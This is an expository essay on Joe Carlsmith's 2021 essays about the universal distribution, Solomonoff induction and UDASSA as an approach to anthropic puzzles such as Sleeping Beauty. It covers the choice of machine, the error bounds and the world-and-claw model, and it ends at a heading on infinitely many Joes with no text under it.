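# Joe Carlsmith on the universal distribution and anthropic reasoning

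## Two essays, the puzzle of who you are, and a prior made from programs

Anthropic reasoning is reasoning from the fact that you exist and make the observations you do, when you can't tell which of several observers you are. Cosmologists run into it when two theories of the universe imply different numbers of observers. Philosophers study it through thought experiments about amnesia, copies and coin tosses. Two rules dominate the subject, and both have consequences that many people refuse to accept. In autumn 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a different approach, which starts from the lengths of computer programs.

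Carlsmith wrote two essays, "On the Universal Distribution" and "Anthropics and the Universal Distribution". The *UDASSA* index page on LessWrong, the discussion forum that carried both, lists their dates as 29 October and 28 November 2021. The first essay is about the universal distribution, which is a prior, a way of giving probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. It gives longer programs lower probabilities, and Carlsmith asks why anyone should trust it. In the second essay, he asks whether the same prior can tell you who and where in the world you should expect to be.

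Both essays grew out of an earlier four-part series, which argued that, of the two standard rules, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is better than the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). The last part, *SIA > SSA, part 4* (Carlsmith, 2021), appeared on 1 October. By the end of the series, Carlsmith preferred SIA but was unhappy with how it works in infinite worlds. Some readers recommended UDASSA, a theory that applies the universal distribution to the question of which observer you are, and the second essay is Carlsmith's reply to them.

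### Sleeping Beauty and the two rules

The usual test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga set out in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the wakings feel the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

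One natural answer is 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake whatever happened, so she seems to learn nothing by waking. Elga argues for 1/3. On waking, she could be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, nothing would favour Monday over Tuesday, so the two tails situations must be equally probable. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should give heads 1/2, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin after the Monday waking, and she would then be thinking about a fair coin that nobody had yet tossed. So heads-and-Monday is as probable as tails-and-Monday. All three situations are therefore equally probable, and heads gets 1/3.

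Elga concedes that Beauty learns nothing new about what the world is like, but the date now bears on the coin, because if it is Tuesday, the coin cannot have landed heads. To represent this uncertainty, Elga borrows the philosopher David Lewis's idea of a centred world, which is a possible world with a marked person and time. The two tails situations are then the same world with different centres. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, found opinion still split between 1/2 and 1/3, and rejected both views in favour of a hybrid.

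SIA is the general rule behind the answer 1/3. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible world by n, the number of observers in that world who could be you, given everything you know, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In Beauty's case, the rule has to count observer-moments, which are stretches of experience too brief to contain a noticeable change, so that her two wakings after tails count as two. Heads gets 1/2 × 1 and tails gets 1/2 × 2, so after rescaling, heads has probability 1/3.

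Under SSA, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, you reason as if you were a random member of some reference class of observers in your world. The class may include observers you know you are not. If r is the size of the class, you multiply each world's prior by n/r. *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias*, extends the rule from observers to observer-moments. If the class contains only Beauty's wakings during the experiment, the fraction is 1/1 on heads and 2/2 on tails, so she stays at 1/2, the usual SSA answer.

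### What goes wrong with each

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the field to two theories of a finite universe. The first implies a trillion trillion observers and the second a trillion trillion trillion, and the evidence so far favours neither. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to settle the matter when a philosopher who follows SIA tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more probable. Even if the experiment favoured the first theory by a thousand to one, the philosopher would give odds of a billion to one on the second.

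Bostrom's chapter rules out any theory that relies on SIA, unless someone produces a very strong defence against this case. Carlsmith attempts one, granting that the result is bad but arguing that it is Elga's reasoning on a larger scale. If Beauty wakes a trillion times on tails instead of twice, the argument for 1/3 becomes an argument for near-certainty that the coin landed tails. Carlsmith also defends a narrower version of SIA than Bostrom's. In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, a critique of SIA, the astronomer Milan Ćirković uses Bostrom's definition, on which you should favour hypotheses with many observers. On Carlsmith's version, extra observers count only if they could be you. If two theories both put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and the extra observers on the second theory can all see that they live somewhere else, SIA gives you no reason to favour either theory.

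The trouble with SSA is that its answers depend on the reference class r, and the rule doesn't specify which class to use. Carlsmith imagines that God tosses a fair coin. On heads, God creates one human in a white room and nine chimpanzees in a jungle, and on tails, ten humans in white rooms. You wake in a white room. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, people in your position make up a tenth of it on heads and all of it on tails, so the probability of heads is 1/11. If chimpanzees don't belong, the fraction is 1 either way and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Even SSA's answer of 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty depends on who else is around. If ten onlookers each add one observer-moment to the class, Beauty's awakenings make up 1/11 of it on heads and 2/12 on tails, so the probability of heads is 6/17, or about 0.35.

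If the reference class includes only people who share all your evidence, n and r are always equal, so under this rule the numbers can never change your credences. Suppose God makes ten people either way, and gives red jackets to one of them on heads and to all ten on tails. You see that your jacket is red. This clearly favours tails by ten to one, yet the narrow class leaves your credence in tails at 1/2. Bostrom proposes letting different observer-moments use different classes, so that someone who has just learned a relevant fact is no longer in the same class as someone who hasn't. Carlsmith objects that this amounts to redrawing the class until it gives the answer one wanted.

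SSA also produces presumptuous philosophers. In the doomsday argument as Ćirković presents it, either about 100 billion humans will ever live or 10^18 will, and you are roughly the sixty-billionth. With all humans as the reference class, that birth rank is ten million times more probable if the total is 100 billion, so SSA shifts the odds towards early extinction by that factor without any evidence about actual dangers. This is a large part of why Carlsmith thinks the presumptuous philosopher cannot decide between the two rules.

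### A million people or infinitely many

SIA has a worse problem, which makes a new approach attractive. God tosses a fair coin. On heads, God creates a million identical people, all called Joe, in a million numbered white rooms. On tails, God creates infinitely many Joes in infinitely many such rooms. You wake up as one of the Joes and can't tell which.

If there are a finite number N of Joes on tails, SIA gives heads a probability of 1,000,000/(1,000,000 + N). This is 1/2 when N is a million and about one in a million when N is a trillion, and it approaches zero as N grows without limit. With infinitely many Joes, a follower of SIA therefore becomes certain of tails. Because Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero, no later discovery could persuade them that the universe is finite.

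SIA then requires spreading that certainty evenly over the Joes, but no probability works, because the total is infinite if each Joe gets the same positive probability, however small, and zero if each gets zero. Infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number, might help, but Carlsmith understands them to have their own problems. SSA has the same difficulty, since it also divides the probability of a world equally among the people in it who could be you.

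Comparing one infinite world with another is no easier. A world with a Joe in every corner and a world with one Joe per galaxy both contain infinitely many Joes, so multiplying by n can't distinguish them. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* gives a less fanciful example. You would like to say that your experience is much better evidence that you are a living thing on a planet than that you are a "Boltzmann brain", a brain formed by chance fluctuations in nearly empty space. But in a spatially infinite universe, infinitely many observers have exactly your experience on either hypothesis. You could count the Joes inside an ever larger sphere and see whether their density converges, but that requires choosing how the region grows, and in some worlds the density never converges.

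### A prior over programs

The universal distribution is a prior over strings of symbols and does not use a headcount. Carlsmith builds it on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program any other computer can run. His version has a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape, and a work tape for calculations. It uses three symbols: 0, 1 and X. The machine reads its input only up to and including the first X, and the part it reads is the program. For example, if the input is 1011X010X…, the program is 1011X.

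Nobody tells you what is on the input tape, so you suppose that a fair three-sided coin filled each cell. The chance that the input begins with a particular program is then (1/3)^length, counting the X. The five symbols of 1011X give 1/243, and every additional symbol divides the chance by three. The prior probability that the output begins with a string s is the total for all the programs that would make it do so:

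M(s) = the sum of (1/3)^length(p) over every program p whose output begins with s.

As a toy example of the sum, suppose that the seven programs of three symbols or fewer behave as follows on some machine (the outputs are invented).

| Program | Weight | Output begins |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1/3 | 111 |
| 0X | 1/9 | 011 |
| 1X | 1/9 | 000 |
| 00X | 1/27 | 010 |
| 01X | 1/27 | 100 |
| 10X | 1/27 | 001 |
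| 11X | 1/27 | nothing, ever |

Two of the seven programs, 0X and 00X, print an output that begins 01. Together they contribute 1/9 + 1/27 = 4/27 to M(01), the prior probability of such an output. Longer programs may add up to 8/27, because they matter only if the first three flips contain no X, which has probability (2/3)^3 = 8/27. So M(01) is between 4/27 and 12/27, or about 0.15 and 0.44. Short programs usually contribute most of the total in such sums, so people often replace the full calculation with the length of the shortest program that prints the string, which is close to the string's Kolmogorov complexity.

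The closing X keeps these weights from adding up to more than 1. A program ends at its first X, so no program is the beginning of another, and a sequence of coin flips begins with exactly one program, or with none if no X ever comes up. If every string counted as a program, there would be 3^L programs of length L, each with weight (1/3)^L. The weights at each length would add up to 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. With the X, there are only 2^(L−1) programs of length L, and the weights over all lengths add up to exactly 1. Some of that weight goes to programs like 11X that never print anything, so the probabilities of the possible outputs can add up to less than 1 before rescaling, a technicality that Carlsmith leaves aside.

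### Learning from the output, and why nobody can finish the sum

Solomonoff induction, invented by Ray Solomonoff, is prediction by Bayesian updating from this prior. As the output appears, you discard each program that conflicts with it and rescale the weights of the remaining programs to add up to 1. The probability that the next symbol is a, given that you have seen s, is M(sa)/M(s).

Suppose you have seen 01 in the toy example. This rules out five of the seven short programs. The remaining two, 0X and 00X, have weights in the ratio three to one. Next, 0X prints a 1 and 00X prints a 0, so, ignoring longer programs, you should assign probability 3/4 to a 1 and 1/4 to a 0. If a 0 then appears, that rules out 0X too, and you would use 00X for further predictions. To apply the method to your own life, you would choose a universal Turing machine, translate your observations into its symbols,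 and treat your experience so far as the beginning of its output.

But no one can do this calculation exactly, even in principle. To calculate M(01), you need to know, for every program, whether its output will ever begin with 01. Running a program may not tell you, because some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, and some run forever without printing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, which is known as the halting problem. Whether a program will ever print a given string is undecidable for the same reason.

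Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with a search for programs that print 01101. X and 1X print something else, but 0X is still running after a million years. You can't safely ignore it, because it might print 01101 the year after you stop watching. It would then be the shortest program to do so, with a weight of 1/9, and would probably dominate the sum.

You can approximate the universal distribution by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that succeeds. The estimate never overshoots, and given unlimited time it converges on the true value. But no general method can tell you at every stage how much is still missing, and while 0X has produced no output, the shortfall could be as large as 1/9. One alternative, the "speed prior", gives less weight to programs that take longer to produce their output, though Carlsmith gathers that it has difficulties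 of its own. Supporters mostly accept that the universal distribution is uncomputable and treat it as an ideal for real reasoners to approximate, and Carlsmith does not press the objection.

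## Is program length a good guide to what is likely?

Supporters often recommend the universal distribution as a precise form of Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler theories deserve more credence. Carlsmith finds this underwhelming on its own, because it doesn't explain why simple theories should be more likely to be true, or why the number of symbols you feed into some machine should measure simplicity. The best case he can find for the universal distribution doesn't assume that simplicity matters.

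### Why long programs must be improbable

Suppose you live in an ordinary physical world, you could write down your observations as a string of 0s and 1s, and a computable process produces them. Then some finite list of steps, perhaps a detailed simulation of the universe, would tell you what you will see next. Any universal Turing machine can carry out those steps given the right program, so you can pick whichever machine you like. You don't know which program is right, but you can avoid excluding it by giving every finite program a probability above zero. You then update as in Solomonoff induction.

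This argument doesn't require a fair coin. You could fill the input tape with a coin weighted a million to one towards 0, or use a different coin for each cell, and long programs would still be improbable. For any positive probability e, at most 1/e programs can have a probability of e or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. If e is 0.01, for example, there are at most 100 such programs. Because there are finitely many, they have a maximum length, and every program longer than that has a probability below e. This is true however small e is, so the probabilities must approach zero as programs get longer.

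The result is much weaker than it sounds, because it allows longer programs to be more probable over any finite range. On Carlsmith's machine, there are 1,023 programs of ten symbols or fewer. You could divide half of your credence among them in proportion to their length, so that each ten-symbol program is ten times as probable as the one-symbol program X, and spread the other half over the longer programs. You could do the same with a million symbols. Carlsmith also imagines a gust of wind that blows each probability onto a different program. The theorem is still true afterwards, because any way of spreading a total of 1 over an infinite list must give very little to most of the list, which has no obvious connection with simplicity.

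In practice, people who use the universal distribution assume much more. They use the fair-coin weights and picture a familiar machine, such as one that runs Python programs. Carlsmith suggests that the fair coin can be defended because it treats all infinite input tapes alike. Short programs get more weight only because more tapes begin with them.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents a theorem that weakens this defence. It applies to the machines standard in the mathematical literature, which can keep reading input while they print. Feeding fair coin flips to every universal machine of this kind gives a collection of distributions. A biased coin gives the same collection, under some technical conditions. So does taking weighted averages of all the hypotheses, using any computable positive weights. One person can therefore get from a fair coin the same distribution that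 another gets from a biased coin and a different machine, so treating the tapes alike is only as neutral as the choice of machine.

### Only a finite constant away

The usual defence of an arbitrary machine is that the choice matters only "up to a finite constant". Suppose a critic prefers another machine to yours. Because your machine is universal, there is a string of 0s and 1s that you can put in front of any program to make your machine imitate the critic's machine running that program. If this prefix has k symbols, every program on the critic's machine has a counterpart on yours that is k symbols longer. For every string s, therefore,

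M(s) on your machine ≥ (1/3)^k × M(s) on the critic's machine.

The number k doesn't depend on s. If the critic's machine is better, you can reply that yours will catch up after finitely many observations.

Carlsmith compares this to a student who hasn't handed in her homework and protests that she would have finished it in some finite amount of time. The size of the number matters, because a prefix of only 20 symbols can lower a program's weight by a factor of 3^20, about 3.5 billion. Evidence can make up for that. If the rival programs as a group spread their weight evenly over the three possible next symbols, each symbol that the right program predicts correctly triples its odds, so 20 symbols make up for the prefix. But if two programs predict exactly the same observations, no evidence can change the ratio of their weights, which is fixed by the choice of machine.

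Hal Finney, an early proponent of UDASSA, wrote in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005) that one machine may make heads more probable on a coin toss while another makes tails more probable, and they can't both be right.

*All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) collects estimates of how long these prefixes are for machines that people might actually choose. Each bit is a factor of two, so even 100 bits is a factor of about 10^30. Andrei Kolmogorov guessed that reasonable choices would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Leonid Levin wanted the difference down to tens of bits, because program length appears as an exponent in the formulas that matter. Bauwens and colleagues also offer a rough analogy with early home computers, on which an interpreter for a language such as Pascal could fit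 into a few kilobytes, which suggests between 10,000 and 100,000 bits.

A human life contains a lot of evidence to set against this. Carlsmith tries a figure of ten megabytes a second for thirty years, which comes to nearly 10^17 bits. Most of that is repetitive, but for familiar machines the defence may well work, at least for hypotheses that predict different things. It fails for universal machines in general, because there is no limit to how long the prefix can be. For example, a machine could work normally if its input begins with a million 0s, and given any other input, print everything you have seen so far, followed by your desk turning into an elephant. This machine is universal, since after a million 0s it can do anything a normal machine can, but it gives almost all its weight to the desk turning into an elephant.

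In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that mixing any universal prior with any computable hypothesis produces another universal prior, even if the hypothesis gets 99.9 per cent of the weight.

### What the error bound guarantees

Supporters can cite Solomonoff's proof that if a computable process generates your observations, the total error of your predictions is finite, even over an infinite future. In the simplest case, one program of length L prints your whole stream of observations. However long a stretch s of the stream you have seen, that program contributes (1/3)^L to M(s), so M(s) can never fall below (1/3)^L. But M(s) is also the product of the probabilities you gave to each symbol just before it appeared. Whenever you give the next symbol less than 1/2, the product falls by more than half. This can happen at most log₂(3) × L times, or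 about 1.58L. For a program of 100 symbols, that is at most 158 times, however long you live.

You can't use the theorem to predict when the surprises will come. Leike and Hutter point out that if the shortest correct program has more than m symbols, nothing guarantees that you will get even one of the first m predictions right. Since you don't know the length of the true program, you can't tell how many surprises are still to come.

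Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reply that the choice of machine matters only for short strings. They agree that, for any short string and any continuation, some machine predicts that continuation. They propose putting everything you already know, perhaps the whole of science, in front of the string so that it is no longer short. This helps if you fix the machine before you look at the data. Sterkenburg explains why the order matters. If you fix two machines and then let the data grow, their measures of complexity per symbol converge. But if you fix the data, however long, and then choose the machines, as with the elephant machine, the probabilities that two machines give to that data can differ by any factor.

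The usual answer to uncomputability, that real reasoners can approximate the ideal, conflicts with the appeal to convergence. Sterkenburg takes this dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. Two exact universal predictors will almost certainly converge if the source is computable, but two computable approximations need not. You therefore can't use approximation to deal with uncomputability and also use convergence to deal with the choice of machine. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a partial answer. If an approximation is accurate enough on average, changing the machine doesn't change the form of the guarantee. But the constants may be large, because they grow exponentially with the length of the translation between machines.

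The bound supports Occam's razor less than it seems to. In the derivation above, (1/3)^L matters only because it is positive. If the true program had some other weight w, you would be badly surprised at most log₂(1/w) times, whether the program was short or long. Sterkenburg concludes that the guarantee comes from including every computable hypothesis, and finds it unclear what a preference for simplicity adds. Carlsmith suspected as much, and wondered whether such theorems amount to a rigorous way of saying that Bayesian updating works eventually if you haven't ruled out the truth.

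The guarantee also covers only prediction. Leike and Hutter consider an idealised agent that tries to get as much reward as it can. They construct a universal prior that gives heavy weight to a world in which the agent will never be rewarded again if it departs from some fixed routine. As long as the routine yields more than a small minimum of reward, the agent sticks to it, and so never gets evidence that it could depart and still be rewarded. No finite constant limits the harm that a prior can do to choices of this kind.

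### The search for a natural machine

Someone suggested to Carlsmith that the choice of machine could be made less arbitrary by picking one that suits known physics. The laws of our universe seem to fit into a fairly short Python program, so a Python-like machine would have made our universe likely, which is perhaps a reason to adopt it. Carlsmith finds this strange, because the prior is supposed to be what you expect before you know any physics, and evidence should change your conclusions but not your prior. Still, he allows that the distinction between choosing a prior and updating it may not be sharp, since a reasoner who started with a different machine would also come to favour programs that begin by imitating Python.

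*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies a reasoner who spreads credence over all universal machines and updates on a set of data. The updated prior is identical to the universal distribution on some single machine, so learning from data and switching machines can be equivalent. This equivalence makes switching harmless only if you count the evidence once. If you choose Python because it suits physics, you can't then cite the success of physics as further evidence for your Python-based prior.

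Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice either. Young proves that taking weighted averages of universal distributions gives you the same set of distributions, so you have to choose weights instead of a machine. In 2010, the physicist Markus Müller tried to derive the weights from how easily machines simulate one another, but Leike and Hutter report that the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. They also consider allowing only machines with a short translation to some reference machine, but then you have to choose the reference machine.

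*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a more practical approach, in which everyone agrees on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people settle on because it stands out. They would then reach their favourite languages through translations. This would keep people's constants small and comparable, but their agreement would not be evidence that the world is likely to be simple by the agreed standard.

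What would supply such evidence is a view that Carlsmith calls "simplicity realism". On this view, simplicity is an objective matter, on which all or most sufficiently intelligent beings in any world could agree, and there is one true prior that reflects it. Finney hoped for something similar, that one machine would someday turn out to be the obvious "unit" machine and all others variants of it, while admitting that this might sound unlikely. Carlsmith has two doubts. If "simple" means having a short program, calling a machine simple only makes sense relative to some other machine, and the argument goes in a circle. If it means something more intuitive, supporters are relying on an undefined idea, although defining simplicity was supposed to be one of the theory's great achievements. Carlsmith also worries that realists may be mistaking the way human brains happen to process information for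 a deep fact about all possible worlds. (Some people accept that the choice is arbitrary and read the weights as degrees of care.)

A reader on LessWrong offered a different standard, that a well-designed machine has no parts you could remove without making it work any worse as a universal machine. A machine that is normal except that it starts out nearly certain that you will get rich if you smear yourself with pumpkin pie filling and climb the Eiffel Tower fails this standard, because it has extra parts. The standard gives a good reason to reject the elephant machine, but as the reader conceded, it begs the question, because what counts as a part depends on the concepts you use to think about designs. It also leaves too many candidates, since different programming languages can each be free of extra parts and still need hundreds of bits to translate into one another.

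Müller now deals with the choice of machine in another way. In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), he defends a theory whose only statistical claims are those that hold for every universal machine, and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen criticises it. Nobody can then object that the machine was chosen to get a particular result. But the theory gives no definite probability for what you will see next, because for any finite record and any continuation of it, some universal machine makes that continuation likely.

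### Uncomputable worlds, simulations and the encoding of experience

The case for the prior started from the aim of ruling nothing out, but it assumed a computable world, so the prior gives every uncomputable world probability zero. Finney, who credits the point to Wei Dai, gives the example of a device that solves the halting problem. Unless you are certain that no such device can exist, you shouldn't adopt a prior that rules it out. Carlsmith doesn't accept a reply he has heard, that prediction is hopeless in an uncomputable world anyway, because Solomonoff induction is itself uncomputable and its supporters still say plenty about what it would predict. He thinks it is better to use the universal distribution only for the credence you give to computable worlds, though this leaves you without guidance for the rest.

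An especially awkward uncomputable world is one containing an "anti-inductor", which works out what Solomonoff induction will predict and then shows you the opposite. The universal distribution excludes this world because it would have to compute something uncomputable. In Carlsmith's words, the method is great "as long as no one can actually run it". Carlsmith also asks whether approximations of Solomonoff induction would face approximate anti-inductors. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which Sterkenburg retells, shows that they would. For any computable method of predicting 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by running the method at each step and writing down a symbol to which it gives a probability of no more than 1/2. If the method gives 0.7 to a 1, we write 0. The sequence is computable, and its program need not be much longer than the method's, yet the method never learns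 to predict it.

Even in a computable world, good predictions need not give you a true picture of reality. The universal distribution ignores how long a program takes to run. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and it can imitate any computer. Suppose that some Game of Life world would eventually simulate our physics, and that specifying that world and picking out your observations in it takes fewer symbols than doing the same with our physics directly. The universal distribution would then give more weight to the hypothesis that you live in a simulation on a grid. Both programs print the same observations, so no experience could show you that this hypothesis was wrong. Finney derived from this worry the prediction that no substantially simpler program produces observers nearly as easily as our universe does.

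Carlsmith mentions a stranger possibility, that the inhabitants of a simple world might realise how much weight the prior gives them and run simulations to influence its predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops this argument and credits it to Paul Christiano. In Müller's theory, the conflict between prediction and reality doesn't arise, because there is no fundamental external world for the predictions to misrepresent. McQueen believes there is such a world, and so can't avoid the conflict this way.

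Finally, you have to turn your experience into symbols. Carlsmith suggests imagining a robot that predicts the colour values its cameras will record, but people see milk or a fire engine rather than raw pixels, and their experience is already sorted into concepts and coloured by feeling. Another LessWrong reader proposed recording each nerve fibre as 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't, but the resulting string may not capture what it is like to see red. In Müller's theory, the choice between many encodings doesn't matter. For example, its predictions stay the same if you consistently swap 0s and 1s, so that 0011111 becomes 1100000. But the theory still assumes that a finite string can describe everything about you at a given moment. Carlsmith is also uneasy, more broadly, about treating a person as an eye outside the world that watches symbols go by, when people are physical parts of the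 world they are trying to predict. None of these problems is among Carlsmith's main worries.

Carlsmith's main worry is how quickly people move from a vague liking for simple theories to the claim that weighting an arbitrary machine's programs by fair coin flips gives the right probabilities. Carlsmith suspects that they say the machine matters only up to a finite constant while relying on a simplicity realism they don't defend. Later work on the choice of machine has made that suspicion harder to answer. Even so, Carlsmith finds the universal distribution interesting and thinks it may be the best formal theory of knowledge available. Any Bayesian can also start from a bad prior and take too long to recover, and any theory has trouble telling apart hypotheses that predict the same experiences. The alternative for most people is what Carlsmith calls "unprincipled muddling", which may contain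 some wisdom but has no error bound.

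## From predicting observations to predicting who you are

If you are certain that you live in a world where Bob is about to see red and Sally is about to see blue, you still need a probability that you are Bob to work out how likely you are to see red. Solomonoff induction gives a probability for the colour you will see, so anyone who uses it already implicitly assigns probabilities to who they might be, and UDASSA makes those probabilities explicit.

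### From a mailing list to a theory

In January 1998, the computer engineer Wei Dai started a mailing list to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. That June, in *possibilities for I and Q* (1998), Dai listed four ways to spread probability over observer-moments. One gives every observer-moment the full universal-distribution weight of its world, which is close to SIA. Dai rejected it immediately because simple worlds with huge numbers of observer-moments would get nearly all the probability. Another divides a world's weight equally among its observer-moments, which is close to SSA. Neither works if a world can contain infinitely many observer-moments. The other two represent each observer-moment directly as a string of 0s and 1s, rather than starting with worlds, and make its probability proportional to the chance that a random program prints that string. These two give the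 same answers about what you are observing now.

One worry is that you are most likely a by-product of counting, because a very short program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever will eventually print every string, including a description of your present experience. In a message to the list in January 1999, Hal Finney set out Dai's answer, which is that a program has to locate your mind as well as create it. Pointing to the right number in the endless output takes a huge amount of information, so the counting program contributes almost nothing.

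Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, summarized the theory as the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption. Paul Christiano independently reached the same idea in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (April 2011). According to Issa Rice's wiki page on UDASSA, Dai replied that this had been his own main approach until he gave it up for updateless decision theory, in which you decide what to do without first asking who you probably are, and Christiano added a note crediting him. Marcus Hutter had published a close relative in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009). Hutter argues that a perfect description of the universe may predict nothing without a description of where the observer is, and that you should choose the pair with the shortest total code.

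### Two meanings of "absolute"

Finney and Christiano mean different things by the absolute self-selection assumption. *Summary of UDASSA*, a web version of Finney's post, presents it as a variant of Bostrom's SSA, on which you should think of your present observer-moment as randomly selected from all observer-moments in the universe. Bostrom had already extended SSA to observer-moments, so, as Carlsmith points out, Finney's assumption is Bostrom's with one reference class built in. The selection also favours observer-moments with a high probability under the universal distribution. Finney predicted from this that the whole future should not contain vastly more people than are alive today, a conclusion close to that of the doomsday argument.

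Finney adds that only "information objects" exist, including integers, programs, universes and observer-moments. You might then ask why you aren't the number 3, which is much simpler than you. Finney answers that nobody can relate to being a number, so we should compare ourselves only with objects of a similar nature and complexity.

Christiano's version departs further from ordinary thinking. Most people who decide that a lawful universe is the simplest explanation of their experience then conclude that the universe is real. Christiano skips that step and treats the probabilities of experiences as basic. A reader of *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* objected that this favours solipsism, because a universe plus a pointer to your mind can't be simpler than your mind alone. Christiano replied that the approach was solipsistic by definition, though in an empty way, since other people's experiences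 are probably just as easy to describe. He also suspects, following the physicist Max Tegmark, that you are conscious as long as your thoughts are mathematically possible.

Both versions assign probabilities to individual observer-moments, which is one reason Dai became dissatisfied. Suppose someone copies you and later copies the copy, so there are three of you. UDASSA can assign weights to the three experiences, but it has no rule for linking one moment to the next, so you can't use it to work out beforehand whether your probability of ending up as the original is 1/2 or 1/3.

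Carlsmith thinks the claims about what exists confuse the issue. They amount to a sweeping theory of reality, which Finney and Christiano barely argue for in their posts, and the anthropic part doesn't depend on them. You can use the universal distribution and still believe in physical objects and a single real world. The reference class of conscious observer-moments also seems to add little, since the universal distribution supplies the probabilities. Carlsmith therefore asks what follows if you "Just Do Solomonoff Induction".

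### A world and a claw

Not much follows without some idea of what the shortest programs that print your observations look like. Supporters usually make two assumptions, which Carlsmith names after parts of the machine. The *work-tape assumption* is that these programs make the machine simulate a world and then extract some observer's observations from it. Carlsmith pictures the extraction as a computational claw that reaches into the simulated world and pulls out what Bob or Sally sees. The *input-tape assumption* is that each program has one part that codes for the world and a separate part that codes for the claw.

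If both are true, and the world takes w symbols and the claw c symbols, the program's weight is

(1/3)^(w + c) = (1/3)^w × (1/3)^c.

Bob and Sally live in the same world, so w is the same for both, and only the lengths of their claws matter. You are more likely to be whichever has the shorter claw. Supporters can then describe the theory as Occam's razor for centred worlds.

The usual argument for the work-tape assumption is that your observations contain so much data that writing down the laws of physics and finding you should take fewer symbols than listing the data directly. Carlsmith compares this to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape generated by a very short formula. Giving the formula and the coordinates of a detailed region is easier than describing every point in it. Finney estimated that about 300 bits would locate a brain-sized region in the visible universe and that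 the whole claw might need fewer than 1,000, while a direct description of one observer-moment would take gigabytes at least.

Even if Finney's figures are right, they only show that the world-and-claw program is shorter than a direct listing. Carlsmith worries that people are comparing the two options that come to mind and forgetting the other computable ones. A commenter on Christiano's post had suggested compressing the direct description, or simulating a world much smaller and simpler than ours that still contains the right mental state. The commenter wondered whether all of general relativity and quantum mechanics is really implicit in the mind of Socrates.

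Finney also saw a difficulty in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe constantly splits into branches. Picking out your branch could take so much information that the claw would be longer than a direct listing of your experience. Christiano hopes to avoid this by adding up all the random choices that lead to the same experience, but Carlsmith sets the quantum question aside.

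Carlsmith considers another argument, prompted by Christiano's posts, that because we are in fact observers in an external world and Solomonoff induction converges on the truth, the most probable programs must simulate a world and extract an observer's data. In some moods, Carlsmith finds this question-begging. If you are unsure whether the prior favours an external world, it seems like cheating to assume both that there is one and that the prior will find it. Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't help, because it covers only predictions. Christiano told Carlsmith that he didn't straightforwardly endorse the world-and-claw picture.

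Carlsmith has greater doubts about the input-tape assumption. A program can specify the physics first and the claw second, but nobody has given much reason to think that the shortest program always does. A program that used the same symbols for both jobs might be shorter. Suppose a string s codes for your world. A short extra instruction could tell the machine to read s again as a set of coordinates and extract whoever is there. That person would be far easier to find than their neighbours, only because their address happens to match the laws of physics as written in some arbitrary language. A LessWrong reader made the related suggestion that describing a universe may itself require choosing coordinates, in which case you could put the observer at the centre. The length of the claw would then depend on how you had described the world.

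### Joes in numbered rooms

To see what the assumptions imply, Carlsmith invents a simple claw, which consists of an instruction to extract the observations of the person in a numbered room, followed by the room number in binary. God tosses a fair coin and creates one Joe in room 0 on heads, or two Joes in rooms 0 and 1 on tails. If the two worlds take equally long programs, all three possible Joes do too, because 0 and 1 are both one digit long. The three Joes are then equally probable, so heads gets 1/3, which is also the probability of heads under SIA in Sleeping Beauty.

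Relabeling the rooms 1 and 2, with nothing else changed, raises the probability of heads to 3/7, or about 0.43. Carlsmith doesn't work out this version, but the result follows from his assumptions. In binary, 2 is written 10, so the second Joe on tails needs an extra digit and gets a third of the weight of each of the others. The three Joes' weights are therefore in the ratio 3 : 3 : 1. Rice's page uses a different claw, which gives another answer. If one bit encodes whether the coin landed heads or tails, and only tails needs a second bit to encode which waking it is, heads gets 1/2 and each tails waking gets 1/4.

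If God makes a million Joes in rooms 1 to 1,000,000, SIA and SSA both give you a one in a million chance of being any particular Joe. With the numbered claw, specifying Joe 1 takes one digit and specifying Joe 10 takes four, since 10 is 1010 in binary. Those three extra digits mean you are 3^3, or 27, times as likely to be Joe 1 as Joe 10. Carlsmith calls this "soul magnetism", as though God threw a soul into the world and the low-numbered Joes pulled on it harder. He calls SIA with soul magnetism "weird SIA", and thinks it is roughly what UDASSA's supporters expect from their theory.

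### Infinitely many Joes

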